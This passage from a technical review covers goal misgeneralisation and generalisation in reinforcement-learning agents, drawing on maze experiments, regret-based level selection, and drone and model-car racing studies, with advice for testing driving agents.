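The likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channels, so an agent can use either one to find a yellow line. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects and tends to choose the line. An apparent preference for shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

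To check this, the researchers compared each agent's preference between a green line and a red line with its preference between a yellow gem and a red line, all on a black background. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, so the choice of channel explains much, but not all, of the behaviour. A red line on black appears in only one channel, so agents trained to reach it should all have learned the same cue. Yet 100 such agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and this result remains unexplained.

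Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one random seed in 512 produces a particular goal, a test of five agents has only about a 1 per cent chance of including an agent with that goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape. A driving agent trained on varied scenery might depend less on a single colour channel.

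### Cues that stand out

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young, examines how the choice of training goal affects later preferences. Their agents received images of 8-by-8 mazes and learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 more trained on one goal and then a second. The main analysis covered these 108 agents. Another 190 trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

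Each agent then faced 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. The researchers ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three-quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score, like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The scores came from the same agent's other choices in the test, so this figure does not measure how well training predicts preferences.

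Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Colour sometimes mattered more, though. The agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects, while the one trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses. The colour-channel results differ from these, and the two studies used different networks and images, so a tester can't assume that a driving agent will generally favour shape or colour.

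The agent will probably favour whichever cue its network can extract most easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier research in which image networks sometimes relied on an easy cue even when a harder one was more predictive.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of prominence in a maze where a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese. In most training levels, the cheese lay on a dish. The agent's input was a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. When only one grid marked the dish, agents usually learned to seek the cheese, even if the cheese and dish were apart in only a few levels. When the researchers added identical copies of the dish grid, agents trained on randomly drawn levels became much more likely to seek the dish. The copies added no new information and the reward was the same, so the dish's greater prominence must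 have caused the change.

### What the agent learned first

Earlier training can leave a lasting preference. One of Brown and Young's agents learned to reach a blue diamond in its first stage of training and a red cross in its second. Afterwards, it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage. The same pattern appeared across the agents trained in two stages.

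An old preference can also prevent a new one from forming. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond could find a red cross by continuing to look for red. Training on the cross strengthened its preference for red, but left it with a much weaker preference for the cross shape than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

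The researchers explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The table $S$ describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

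$$P = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

The simulation starts from the same ten numbers for every agent. It repeatedly adjusts $w$ to make reaching the training goal more likely, and stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed level. For a two-stage agent, it then continues from the resulting $w$ with the second goal. It then calculates the values of the test objects and predicts which one the agent will choose. The researchers fitted $S$ and two other settings to 57 numbers describing the agents' observed choices, and used the same three settings for every agent.

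According to the fitted table, when training raises the value of a red cross by 1, the value of a blue cross rises by about 0.63 and that of a red ring by about 0.25. The method therefore predicts that this agent will generally follow the shape when colour and shape conflict.

It also explains why an old preference can block a new one. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has some value because it is red. According to the fitted numbers, its value has to rise only about half as far as it would in an untrained agent, so training stops before the cross shape has gained much value. The old preference for diamonds largely remains because the second stage mainly changes the values of red and of crosses.

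Using only an agent's training history, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, though the researchers had fitted it to the same data. Accuracy was 79.03 per cent when they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The prediction error was only slightly higher on agents held out from the fitting.

| Version of the method | Preferred object predicted correctly |
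|---|---|
| Full method | 87.71% |
| Treats both stages as simultaneous | 87.10% |
| Ignores the first stage | 77.28% |

The agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages adds little to the accuracy. Each of the 298 agents had only one seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed mattered in the colour-and-shape maze. The study also used one network design, one algorithm and mazes with only a few features. A road scene can't be described by a few features, so a tester could not simply apply the fitted table to a car.

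In image classifiers, later training can sometimes undo the benefit of earlier training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks tended to rely on a texture if it predicted the label very reliably early in training. Making the texture less predictive early on reduced this reliance, but further training on images where the texture reliably predicted the label could quickly bring it back.

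### Simple goals before accurate ones

An agent's goal can also change within a single stage of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed agents as they learned to find cheese in an open grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest.

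The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. It went directly to the cheese only later in training. The agent started with a simple habit that led to the corner, even though most episodes penalised it for ignoring the cheese. If training had stopped early, a tester might have found an agent that competently went to the corner instead of the cheese.

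The researchers' theory describes this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. A policy counts as simple if a comparatively large region of network weights gives nearly the same result. With little experience, learning favours a simple policy even if its regret is higher. A more complex policy takes over after about $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

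Here $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\delta G$ is the difference in average regret. If episodes where the cheese is not in the corner become ten times rarer, $\delta G$ becomes about ten times smaller. The agent then needs somewhat more than ten times as much experience before it switches.

The formula applies to an idealised form of learning, and its exact relation to ordinary training is unknown. The experiments confirmed the broader prediction that regret falls in sudden steps while complexity rises. They used a small grid that the agent could see completely, so they don't indicate how long a driving agent would need.

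### One separating track in 1,000

A high average return can hide failure on rare separating levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret on any level instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big(\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, measured by the intended goal $R$.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training tracks, only one has a pit lane branching off to the left. Returns range from 0 to 1, and a perfect driver earns 1 on every track. One policy follows the left-hand edge perfectly and earns nothing on the track with the pit lane. Another stays on the circuit on every track but drives slightly too slowly.

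| Policy | Each of the 999 ordinary tracks | Pit-lane track | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the left edge | 1.000 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Follow the circuit, slightly slowly | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The left-edge policy has the wrong goal but the higher average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may end with either policy. If it stops only when the largest regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible, it cannot end with the left-edge policy. On a test set in which every track has a pit lane, the left-edge policy would earn 0 and the slower one 0.995.

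Maximising the average return perfectly would also solve the problem, because following the circuit perfectly on all 1,000 tracks earns 1.000. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training may stop slightly short of the maximum, it can still accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every track whenever the share of tracks that separate the two goals is no larger than the permitted shortfall in average return.

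Minimising the largest regret closes this gap because a track's rarity does not reduce its influence. If the agent can tell the tracks apart, some policy has zero regret on all of them, so the minimum is zero. Any policy whose largest regret is at most 0.01 is therefore within 0.01 of the best return on every track and within 0.01 of the best average return on any mixture of them.

Maximising the lowest return would not work as well. Suppose a fallen tree blocks another track completely, so every policy earns 0 there. The lowest return is then 0 for both policies in the table, so it gives no reason to prefer either. No driver could do better on the blocked track, so regret there is also 0, and the pit-lane track still determines the largest regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained maze agents on the levels with the lowest returns, most of the selected levels had cheese that the mouse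 could not reach, and the agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

### Tests in grid worlds

The experiments compared drawing levels at random with two methods that favour levels on which the agent has high regret. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of such levels and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions on which the agent has high regret.

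The three tasks were finding cheese usually placed in a corner, finding cheese usually placed on a dish, and collecting keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with a share of 1 per cent, about a tenth of the share needed when levels were drawn at random. When a separate program calculated each level's exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three tasks, even at 1 in 100,000.

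In the dish task, longer training on random levels helped only a little. When 1 in 1,000 levels were separating levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. When separating levels were rarer, agents trained for 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. However, the regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per training step.

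They also had to encounter a separating level before they could favour it. When the training levels contained none, ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, but failed if the edits could only change the walls and the mouse's starting position.

Estimating regret was the main practical difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret cannot be calculated in complex environments because this requires knowing the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate, which was the highest return the agent had achieved on a level minus its current average return. If an agent's highest and average returns on a track are both 0.2, but a perfect driver would earn 1, its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 0.8. This kind of error probably explains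 why ACCEL, when using the estimate, did worse than drawing levels at random in the task with keys and chests.

According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), a policy can solve every solvable level if the reward meets certain conditions and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing the levels can do better by changing only its own strategy. The grid-world results show that training does not always reach an equilibrium. This mathematical guarantee also requires a correct reward on the rare levels that distinguish the goals.

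Partial observability weakens the guarantee further, and a car with a camera sees only part of the track. Suppose two tracks look identical up to a blind crest, with a straight behind one crest and a sharp bend behind the other. Full throttle earns 1 on the straight and 0 at the bend, while lifting off the throttle earns 0.7 on both, the best possible at the bend. No policy has zero regret on both tracks. Lifting off 70 per cent of the time minimises the larger of the two regrets, giving 0.21 on each track. Reducing regret below 0.21 on any other track, including one with a pit lane, then does nothing to lower the maximum. The grid worlds avoided this problem because the agent could see the whole maze. Their inputs were also simple grids instead of camera images.

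### What to try with a driving agent

A tester who repeats the fork test with different seeds may need more than five agents. If a fifth of seeds lead to a different goal, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the five agents will have that goal. Testing 14 agents gives at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does.

The tester should also record the network's earlier training, including the tasks, rewards, tracks and order of the stages, and the source of any image-processing network it reuses. Suppose a car first learns to follow a yellow line and then trains on tracks where yellow lines and arrow boards always mark the same route. The maze results suggest that it may learn little about the arrows. A car trained without the first stage would be a useful comparison.

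Some training tracks should separate the intended goal from likely proxy goals. For a car that must follow arrows, the yellow line should sometimes lead the wrong way and sometimes be missing. Pit lanes should branch off on both sides. Varying the starting position may also help if a cue is reliable only on the agent's usual path.

The share of such tracks may have to be higher than the 1 to 10 per cent that was enough in the maze games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents and found that reliance on a misleading cue largely disappeared only when the cue was wrong more than about 20 per cent of the time. A tester could train agents with several shares and compare the results.

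Building these tracks deliberately is safer than relying on a generator to produce them. If one generated track in 1,000 has a pit lane, a training set of 100 tracks has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and a method that only selects among those 100 cannot add one. Some separating tracks should also be held out of training, preferably ones with different kinds of junction, because an agent that has learned to ignore pit lanes might still follow the left-hand edge into a service road.

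## Training for tracks the agent has not seen

A designer building an agent for unseen tracks has to choose the training tracks, decide when to replace them, prepare the images, limit overfitting and decide how much of the driving the agent should learn. Each choice helps with only some causes of failure.

| Choice | Failures it can reduce | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training tracks | Memorised trajectories, bends the agent never practised | A faulty reward, a wrong goal that fits every training track |
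| Favouring tracks the agent finds hard | Too little practice at rare bends and junctions | Anything the track generator never draws |
| Processing or altering the images | Reliance on colours, textures and lighting | Hidden bends, a weak learning signal |
| Regularisation | Overfitting in general, jerky steering | Missing practice |
| Learned vision with hand-written control | Memorised trajectories, wrong goals in the controller | Mistakes in finding the road, a limited view |

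### Number and kind of tracks

The clearest evidence that varied training tracks help at racing speed comes from drones. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, policies each trained on one track completed none of 40 unseen courses, while a generalist policy trained on 96 simulated courses at a time completed at least one lap without crashing in 69.8 per cent of its attempts. Both kinds of policy received the drone's exact state and the positions of the next two gates. A generalist policy that flew from images succeeded in 60.8 per cent of attempts.

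The training courses came from a generator that picks random points in space, fits a smooth closed curve called a B-spline to them and places gates along it at roughly equal distances. It rejects courses whose gates are too close together or outside the flying area. When the researchers placed gates at random positions and angles instead, the state-based generalist's score fell by half, from 0.165 to 0.081. The score is an average over the $N$ test courses:

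$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{success}_i}{\text{fastest lap time}_i}$$

where success is 1 for a crash-free run of at least one lap and 0 otherwise.

This comparison favours the spline generator, because 31 of the 40 test courses came from it. The 69.8 per cent therefore mostly measures success on new courses of a familiar kind. People designed the other nine. A real drone using the state-based policy completed all four of those it flew, which suggests that the skill extends at least somewhat beyond the generator.

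The agent also has to train on its tracks together rather than one after another. The same researchers trained a policy on four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each. Each time training moved to a new track, success on the earlier ones fell to zero and never recovered.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse, Unknown, and Cluttered Tracks for Robust Vision-Based Drone Racing*, chose the shapes of the training courses by hand. The drone flies circular courses in both directions, so it practises right turns as well as left, unlike an agent trained on an oval that only turns left. Zigzags add straight flight, and ellipses require the drone to switch between turning and flying straight.

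The method also deals with crashes that end episodes before the agent reaches the later parts of a course. In the first phase of training, the drone can pass through obstacles, but it receives a small penalty that grows with how much of its body is inside them. In the second phase, collisions end the episode. A car could similarly pass through barriers early in training, so that it practised the tenth bend as often as the first. It would still need the second phase, because driving through a barrier could be worthwhile if the penalty were only mild. In real flights, the trained drone crossed unseen courses with obstacles, using a depth camera and rough gate positions.

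When a study tests an agent in "unseen" conditions, the track layout may not be new. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, report a 100 per cent success rate with unseen obstacles, but they trained and tested the drone on the same three racetracks. They also made only ten attempts per track, so the true failure rate on any one track could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

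### Selecting the next track

A generator can supply any number of tracks, but the agent learns little from many of them. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that as the range of possible environments grows, random sampling becomes less likely to include the useful ones. Selecting tracks addresses this by giving the agent more practice on those it can still learn from.

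The best test of selection for driving uses CarRacing, a simple game in which the agent sees the car and the surrounding road from above in a 96-by-96-pixel colour image. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) trained agents on closed tracks made of smooth Bézier curves, with up to 12 control points setting the shape of each track. They then tested the agents, without further training, on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 points.

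| Source of the training tracks | Mean score on the 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 |
| Adversarial generator (PAIRED) | 19 |
| Adversarial generator with replay (REPAIRED) | 293 |
| Replay of hard tracks, plus training on new random ones (PLR) | 408 |
| Replay of hard tracks only (robust PLR) | 534 |

The scores are averages over ten trained agents per method, with ten attempts at each circuit. An agent earns an equal share of 1,000 points for each new piece of road it covers, and loses 0.1 points per time step. With a mean score of 534, the agents therefore covered at least 53 per cent of the road on average. The mean does not give a completion rate, because agents that cover half of every circuit can score about the same as agents that finish half the circuits and fail immediately on the rest.

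Robust prioritised level replay (Robust PLR), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used in mazes, stores up to 8,000 tracks in CarRacing. In about half of the episodes, the agent drives a new random track, and the program scores the track's difficulty without updating the agent. In the other half, the agent trains on a stored track. Ordinary PLR trains on both new and stored tracks, but it scored 126 points lower with twice as much training data. The random tracks had few sharp turns, so training on them probably made the agent revert to driving that suited easy roads.

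PAIRED uses a second agent to measure difficulty, rewarding its generator for tracks on which the second agent outscores the first. In CarRacing, the generator ended up producing simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent, and the first agent became unable to drive even the game's original, easier tracks. Adding replay recovered most of the lost performance, but PAIRED with replay still did worse than training on random tracks. A builder who can't do much tuning should probably start with random tracks and then add replay.

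Jiang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent, an existing CarRacing agent trained for 8.2 billion steps. It averaged 477 across the 20 circuits, which they present as a win for robust PLR, but the two methods each scored higher on ten circuits. AttentionAgent did far better at Monaco (835 against 486) and far worse on the United States circuit (−192 against 381). Its results also come from a single trained agent, so another training run might have changed which method had the higher average.

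The view from above limits what these results show about camera-driven cars. A hedge or crest cannot hide the next bend, and distant road does not shrink to a few pixels. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can handle new road shapes, but provides little evidence about late braking. The car always starts anticlockwise, so it gets more practice turning left than right. Running the circuits clockwise would be a useful extra test.

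Later work on the Formula 1 circuits changed the task, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 534. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* added a second car and a method called MAESTRO, which keeps a separate store of hard tracks for each past opponent because a track's difficulty can depend on the opponent. The tests included races against specialists trained on three of the circuits. Jiang later tested agents on icy versions of the circuits to study a side effect of selecting tracks by difficulty. If icy tracks are harder, a program that favours hard tracks makes ice more common in training than in the test, and the agent may learn to expect ice too often.

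The drone generalist used a simpler rule, replacing a course when the agent's reward on it stopped changing. One version calculates the rank correlation $\rho$ between training time and reward over the last 600 updates, then replaces the course with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}$$

The chance of replacement at an update is about 0.2 per cent if reward is rising steadily and $\rho$ is 0.8, but 91 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.01. The rule does not require an estimate of the best possible lap, but it does not distinguish a course the agent has mastered from one where it always crashes, because reward is flat on both.

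Without weight decay (a form of regularisation), this rule raised the score by about 10 per cent over never replacing a course. Replacing courses at random lowered it by 3 per cent. The 10 per cent gain was modest given that the agent trained on 96 courses at once and went through roughly 3,000 replacements. On these figures, the kind of course mattered more than the number of new ones.

In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) used a second policy to redesign the drone's course to keep it difficult but achievable. They argued that training directly on many layouts can overburden the agent. The generalist is evidence against this, at least when training runs on many courses in parallel. The generalist's developers also tested the *Environment as Policy* method on their 40 courses, where it succeeded in 2.4 per cent of attempts.

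### Preparing the images

Varied layouts don't help an agent that can't interpret the images. In Khanzada and Kwon's experiments, randomly altering the training images greatly raised success without adding any roads. These alterations make colours and lighting less reliable as cues and are much easier to produce than new towns.

The image-based drone received more help. In its 84-by-84 picture, the next gate appeared at full brightness and later gates were progressively dimmer, so brightness indicated their order. The drone also received its rotation, velocity and turning rates as numbers. The reward encouraged it to keep gates in view, and the critic had the full state during training. According to *Bridging Performance and Generalization*, training succeeded only with the gate brightness and the extra numbers.

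Even with this help, the image-based drone probably flew much more slowly. Its best score was 0.052, compared with 0.165 for the state-based one. If the scores and success rates describe the same policies, a typical successful lap took about

$$\frac{0.608}{0.052} \approx 12 \text{ s}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{0.698}{0.165} \approx 4 \text{ s}$$

The two drones are therefore less alike than their success rates of 60.8 and 69.8 per cent suggest. The specialists whose success rate was 0.0 per cent also flew using state information rather than images, so the experiment does not show how an image-based specialist would have done.

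Depth images remove colours and shadows, but they can also remove information that the agent needs. Yu and colleagues point out that gates and obstacles look alike in a depth image, although the drone should fly through gates and avoid obstacles. For a car, a depth image would hide a misleading yellow line, but also the arrow painted on a direction board.

To make their drone look for gates in the depth image, Yu and colleagues added random errors to the gate positions that the policy received. The errors grew when the drone passed more than three gates in an episode and shrank, by a larger proportion, when it passed fewer than three. The critic still received the exact positions, so the learning signal stayed accurate. The same idea might stop a car from relying on a grandstand as a braking mark. The builder could move the grandstand at random between episodes, a little at first and further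 as the car improved.

Builders should also check what else the image contains. The bottom 12 rows of the CarRacing image are a dashboard that shows the car's latest action and current score, and Jiang and colleagues found that agents did better with it than without it. The score rises as the car advances, like the timer that misled the Sonic agents. An agent trained on a single track could use the score to work out where it was and brake at a memorised value. Across thousands of random tracks, the score doesn't help predict the next bend, so the dashboard is much less of a risk.

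### Regularisation

Regularisation means any restriction that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The drone generalist used weight decay, which adds a penalty for large network weights to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Weight decay worked best with $\lambda = 0.00001$. Values at least ten times larger harmed performance or made training unstable. With adaptive course replacement, the score was about 0.111 without weight decay and 0.165 with it, so if nothing else differed, weight decay raised the score by about half. It is one of the easiest measures to try, though the best $\lambda$ for a drone with state inputs may not suit a camera-driven car.

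Yu and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in the commands. Their extra term compares the network's outputs for the current observation $o_t$ and a slightly altered one, $\hat{o}_t$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \lambda_1 D\big(\pi(o_t), \pi(\hat{o}_t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(V(o_t) - V(\hat{o}_t)\big)^2$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The program makes $\hat{o}_t$ by shifting the current observation part of the way towards the next one, or the same distance away from it. In a car, this could reduce the kind of weaving Mares and colleagues saw. It might also delay a sharp response when a hairpin suddenly comes into view, so the builder should check braking points before and after adding it.

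A version of the drone with a recurrent network for memory scored 13.4 per cent lower, mainly because it crashed more often. The drone's state inputs already contained nearly everything it needed, so the result does not apply to a car whose camera loses sight of a bend behind trees.

### Learning the whole task or only part of it

An end-to-end system learns to turn images directly into commands. A modular system divides the work, for example by using a network to find the road and a conventional program to steer. Mares and colleagues switched from an end-to-end system to a modular one during the Learn-to-Race challenge, mainly because learning in the real-time simulator was too slow. They ran one copy of the simulator at a time, and several of their trials lasted 10 to 20 hours at five frames a second, or 180,000 to 360,000 frames. By comparison, the rally agent of Jaritz and colleagues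 trained for 140 million steps.

For their modular system, the team trained a network on more than 25,000 labelled images to mark which pixels belonged to the track. The images were greyscale, and the team randomly flipped, blurred and cropped them or changed their contrast, so that the network would depend less on the look of particular tracks. A program then estimated the centre line of the marked area, picked points on it according to the car's speed and steered towards them. A separate rule estimated how sharply the road curved ahead and chose one of five throttle and brake settings.

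Only the road-finding network had to handle the new track's appearance, and its task was the same on every track. During the practice hour in Las Vegas, the car drove cautiously while the program compared the network's output with the simulator's labels. The program saved the images on which the network made the largest errors and trained the network on them, along with images from older tracks to keep training stable.

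A modular system also makes failures easier to locate. If the network has marked the road correctly and the car still runs wide, the fault is in the steering or speed rules. However, large vision networks can be slow. In its fastest Las Vegas result, the system processed 5.1 images a second at an average of 92.5 km/h, so the car travelled about five metres between images.

The challenge does not prove that modular systems generalise better in principle, because the team's learned drivers never mastered even the training track. Modular systems can, however, work on new courses. *Beauty and the Beast* (Kaufmann, Gehrig and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone that used a network to estimate the positions of the nearest gates and the uncertainty of those estimates, and conventional methods to control its flight. It flew previously unseen courses after a single demonstration flight had supplied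 rough gate locations, and won a 2018 competition by a factor of two. The newer generalist drones show that end-to-end systems can also transfer to new courses with enough varied training.

Some hybrid designs give a learned controller a planned path to follow. Ghignone and colleagues found that this cut the crash rate by a factor of 29 when the car's physics differed from training, but only by a factor of three on their unseen tracks.

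### What the small cars sense

Several recent studies race model cars about a tenth of full size. None of the four cars compared here drives from camera images, so their results are not direct evidence about vision-based agents.

Moustafa and Dusparic (2025), in *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, studied unfamiliar opponents. Kellerman (2026), in *Autonomous Racing on Unseen Tracks Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes a car that Devin Jefferies trained at Stellenbosch University. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, trained their agents entirely on real tracks. Sivashangaran and colleagues used depth measurements.

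| Study | Input | Training tracks | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustafa and Dusparic | LiDAR | One at a time | Same track, new opponents | No evidence about new tracks |
| Kellerman | LiDAR | One | 50 generated tracks | Completed all |
| Siegert and colleagues | Position, motion, race line and track edges | Four | A fifth track, after 15 minutes of practice | Faster than two conventional controllers |
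| Sivashangaran and colleagues | Depth measurements | One environment | Unseen tracks | No collisions |

Although Jefferies's agent had trained on only one track, it completed every lap at up to 8 metres per second, while an ordinary agent completed 46.67 per cent at up to 4. With no failures on 50 tracks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

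The new agent received its distance from the middle of the track as an extra input, calculated from the outermost beams of the laser scan. Its reward also penalised leaving the middle. The reported comparison introduces both changes at once, so either could explain the improvement. The distance has the same meaning on every track, which may have helped the agent to transfer. A camera-driven agent would have to learn to extract this distance from the image.

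Siegert and colleagues gave their car its distance along the track and the track's total length, which would allow it to memorise braking points. The test was also not zero-shot, because the car first practised for 15 minutes on the test track, where the floor had 30 to 39 per cent less grip than in training. It then averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, compared with 10.97 for the better conventional controller. An agent trained from scratch on the test track for about 50 minutes averaged 10.62 seconds, so earlier experience saved a lot of practice time but made little difference to the final speed.

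When the researchers started training on the new track with no stored experience, the car soon drove as badly as it had early on. They avoided this by keeping 5,000 varied samples from the previous tracks.

### What generalisation costs in speed

The drone study compared its state-based generalist with a specialist for each of four courses, none of which the generalist had trained on. The lap times below come from simulation.

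| Course | Generalist (s) | Specialist (s) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | 9% |

*Bridging Performance and Generalization* reports that the generalist was on average 14.52 per cent slower than the specialists, measured as a share of the generalist's own lap times. Measured as a share of the specialists' times, which is the usual meaning of "slower", the average is 18 per cent. The slowdown varied greatly between courses, so a tester should not rely on the average.

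The paper argues against a strict trade-off between speed and generalisation because its generalist was both faster and more reliable than the *Environment as Policy* agent. This shows that the older agent was slower than generalisation required. Generalisation may still reduce speed, however, since the specialists were faster than the generalist on all four courses.

The generalist was slower partly because it could see only two gates ahead, while a specialist had learned the whole course. A camera-driven car may lose more speed, because it also has to slow down for hidden bends. The drone's network was probably large enough, since the generalist matched or beat the specialist's lap times when trained further on a single course, after about 23 per cent as many training iterations. A builder can therefore train a generalist first and turn a copy into a specialist for each known track. The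 copy may no longer drive other tracks well, because the drone quickly forgot earlier courses when it practised one at a time.

A combined score can hide how a method balances speed against safety. With the drone study's formula, an agent that completes 60 per cent of tracks in 5 seconds each scores 0.12, while an agent that completes every track in 10 seconds scores only 0.10. If each crash destroys the vehicle, most owners would choose the slower agent. Capping the vehicle's speed at several levels and reporting the completion rate at each is more informative. This also shows whether a method improved the driving or only slowed the vehicle down.

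### Why a completed track does not reveal the goal

A higher completion rate is good evidence that an agent has become more capable on tracks like those in the test, but weak evidence about its goal, because an agent pursuing a proxy goal can take the same route. In the image-based drone's training, the next gate was always the brightest. A drone that had learned to fly towards the brightest object would therefore complete as many ordinary courses as one that had learned to fly through the gates in order. Placing a bright panel away from the course would help reveal which goal the drone had learned, whereas testing it on more courses from the same generator would not.

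Suppose a tester has 200 unseen tracks, four of which have a pit lane on the left. A specialist completes 150 tracks and crashes on the other 50, including all four with a pit lane. A generalist completes 196 and, on the remaining four, drives into the pit lane without crashing. The completion rate rises from 75 to 98 per cent, but the generalist may have learned the wrong goal. The specialist may have learned the same goal, but it crashed before it could show this by entering the pit lane.

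Better training can therefore replace a capability failure with goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs varied training before it can misgeneralise a goal. If they are right, an agent that drives well on unfamiliar tracks is more likely to misgeneralise than a specialist that crashes at the first unfamiliar bend. Testers should report results separately for tracks where the likely goals would lead to different driving, and record what the car does at each junction.

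A modular system makes part of the goal explicit. The Learn-to-Race winner had a rule to steer along the centre of whatever its network marked as track. If the network marked a pit lane as track, the car might still drive into it, but the tester could see the cause in the marked image. With an end-to-end agent, the tester has to infer the goal from how the car drives.
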